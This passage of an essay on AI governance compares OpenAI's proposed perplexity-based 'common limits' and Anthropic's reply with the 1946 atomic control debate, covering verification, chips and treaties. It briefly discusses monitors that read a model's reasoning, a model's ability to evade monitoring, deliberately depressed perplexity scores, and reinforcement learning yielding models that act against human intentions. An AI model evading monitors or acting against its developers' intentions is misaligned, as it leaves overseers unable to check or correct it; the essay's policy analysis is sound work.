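Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models and expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

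On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not, a gap similar to the one in Baruch's stages.

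Under a common limit, the strongest company would have to stop first and wait while its rivals continued to the same limit. If it were six months ahead and the necessary safeguards took a year to develop, it would lose its whole lead. Under the sequence the United States proposed in 1946, the leader could keep its advantage until everyone else had complied.

The companies would also have to agree on safeguards quickly. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the earlier pace but only seven weeks at the recent one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz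 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this and that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of test text, though Mowshowitz doubted that the acceleration was an artefact.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes Claude, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

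A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores Kaplan used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

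Kaplan also thought the measure easy to game. With almost no effort, a company could adjust its training so that a model appeared to predict text less well but remained just as capable. Most AI tests have to guard against companies inflating their scores. A limit on perplexity instead gives companies a reason to score badly, and keeping the test text secret does not stop them from doing so on purpose.

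His last objection was that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of artificial environments, and he cited evidence that faulty environments had contributed to recent incidents. The shift would also make inspection harder, because reinforcement learning looks much like ordinary use.

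Even an honest comparison between companies would be difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total of 700 on the logarithmic scale. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second seems to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this. But OpenAI took its test text from its own computer code, so the companies would also need a shared text that none of them had used in training.

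A limit might be useful even if it missed a good deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov and his colleagues estimate that open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result applies to the leading closed models, a fixed limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve their predictions would put more effort into everything else.

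Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside perplexity: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, just as the consultants' test for dangerous activities was closer to the bomb than a simple ban on uranium would have been. They are also harder for an outsider to check. An inspector can calculate how much computing a training run used from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model. Checking perplexity requires access to the model and the test text, while for abilities the inspector needs the finished model and has to be confident that the test results show its full ability.

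A treaty between countries that distrust each other could therefore set its legal limit on computing power, which inspectors can measure, and use the other measures to decide when to change that limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who preferred perplexity to computing power for pacing AI, because much recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently. Regular perplexity scores could show how quickly a fixed limit was becoming outdated, and companies would have less reason to falsify the scores if they did not automatically stop the companies' work.

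### How AI differs from atomic energy

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had no equivalent in 1946, when the American government owned the bombs, the plants and most of the knowledge. Private companies now lead, and they can act before governments agree. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Baruch never proposed a small reciprocal exchange of this kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

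A limit that only American companies observed would have little effect once Chinese companies caught up, perhaps in six months. OpenAI's leaders seem to recognize this. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. Private ownership would make such an organization harder to set up. The American government could have handed Oak Ridge to the Authority, but private companies own the data centres, and inspectors would have to keep OpenAI's secrets from Anthropic as well as from China.

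In 1946 only the United States had bombs to give up, so any exchange had to trade American weapons for Soviet openness. An exchange would be easier to arrange between the United States and China, because both have chips, data centres and advanced models and could give up the same kind of thing on the same day. Each might register a tenth of its chips, let inspectors check them, and then register another tenth. The last tenth would still be the hardest, because it would include whatever each government most wanted to hide.

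Stopping is also easier to reverse. A company can save a half-trained model and resume work within hours, so a country that stopped first and found that the other had cheated would lose some time but not its industry. In the earlier example, a state that could gain 10 or lose 30 by moving first needed to be 75 per cent sure of its partner. If it could lose only 5, it would need to be 33 per cent sure. This advantage depends on discovering the cheating quickly. If a few undetected months were enough for the cheater to build a superintelligence, the loss could be greater than anything the delegates of 1946 had to consider. A pause that is easy to end also gives the other side less assurance that it will last.

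Wide commercial use makes the problem worse. In 1946 the United States could have closed Hanford without cutting off anyone's electricity. But companies, hospitals and governments already depend on AI, and the chips that serve them could also train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to work inside a working industry, close to its customers' private data. The 2025 draft reduces the disruption by letting existing services continue, but inspectors would then have far more chips to watch than if everything stopped.

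Hidden chips would lose their usefulness much faster than hidden plutonium, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Chips wear out, and newer ones outclass them within a few years. If governments controlled new production, a secret stock would matter less over time, unless better algorithms allowed its owner to do more with the same chips. Research restrictions would therefore have to last as long as the hidden chips still worked. Other countries would also have to join. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.
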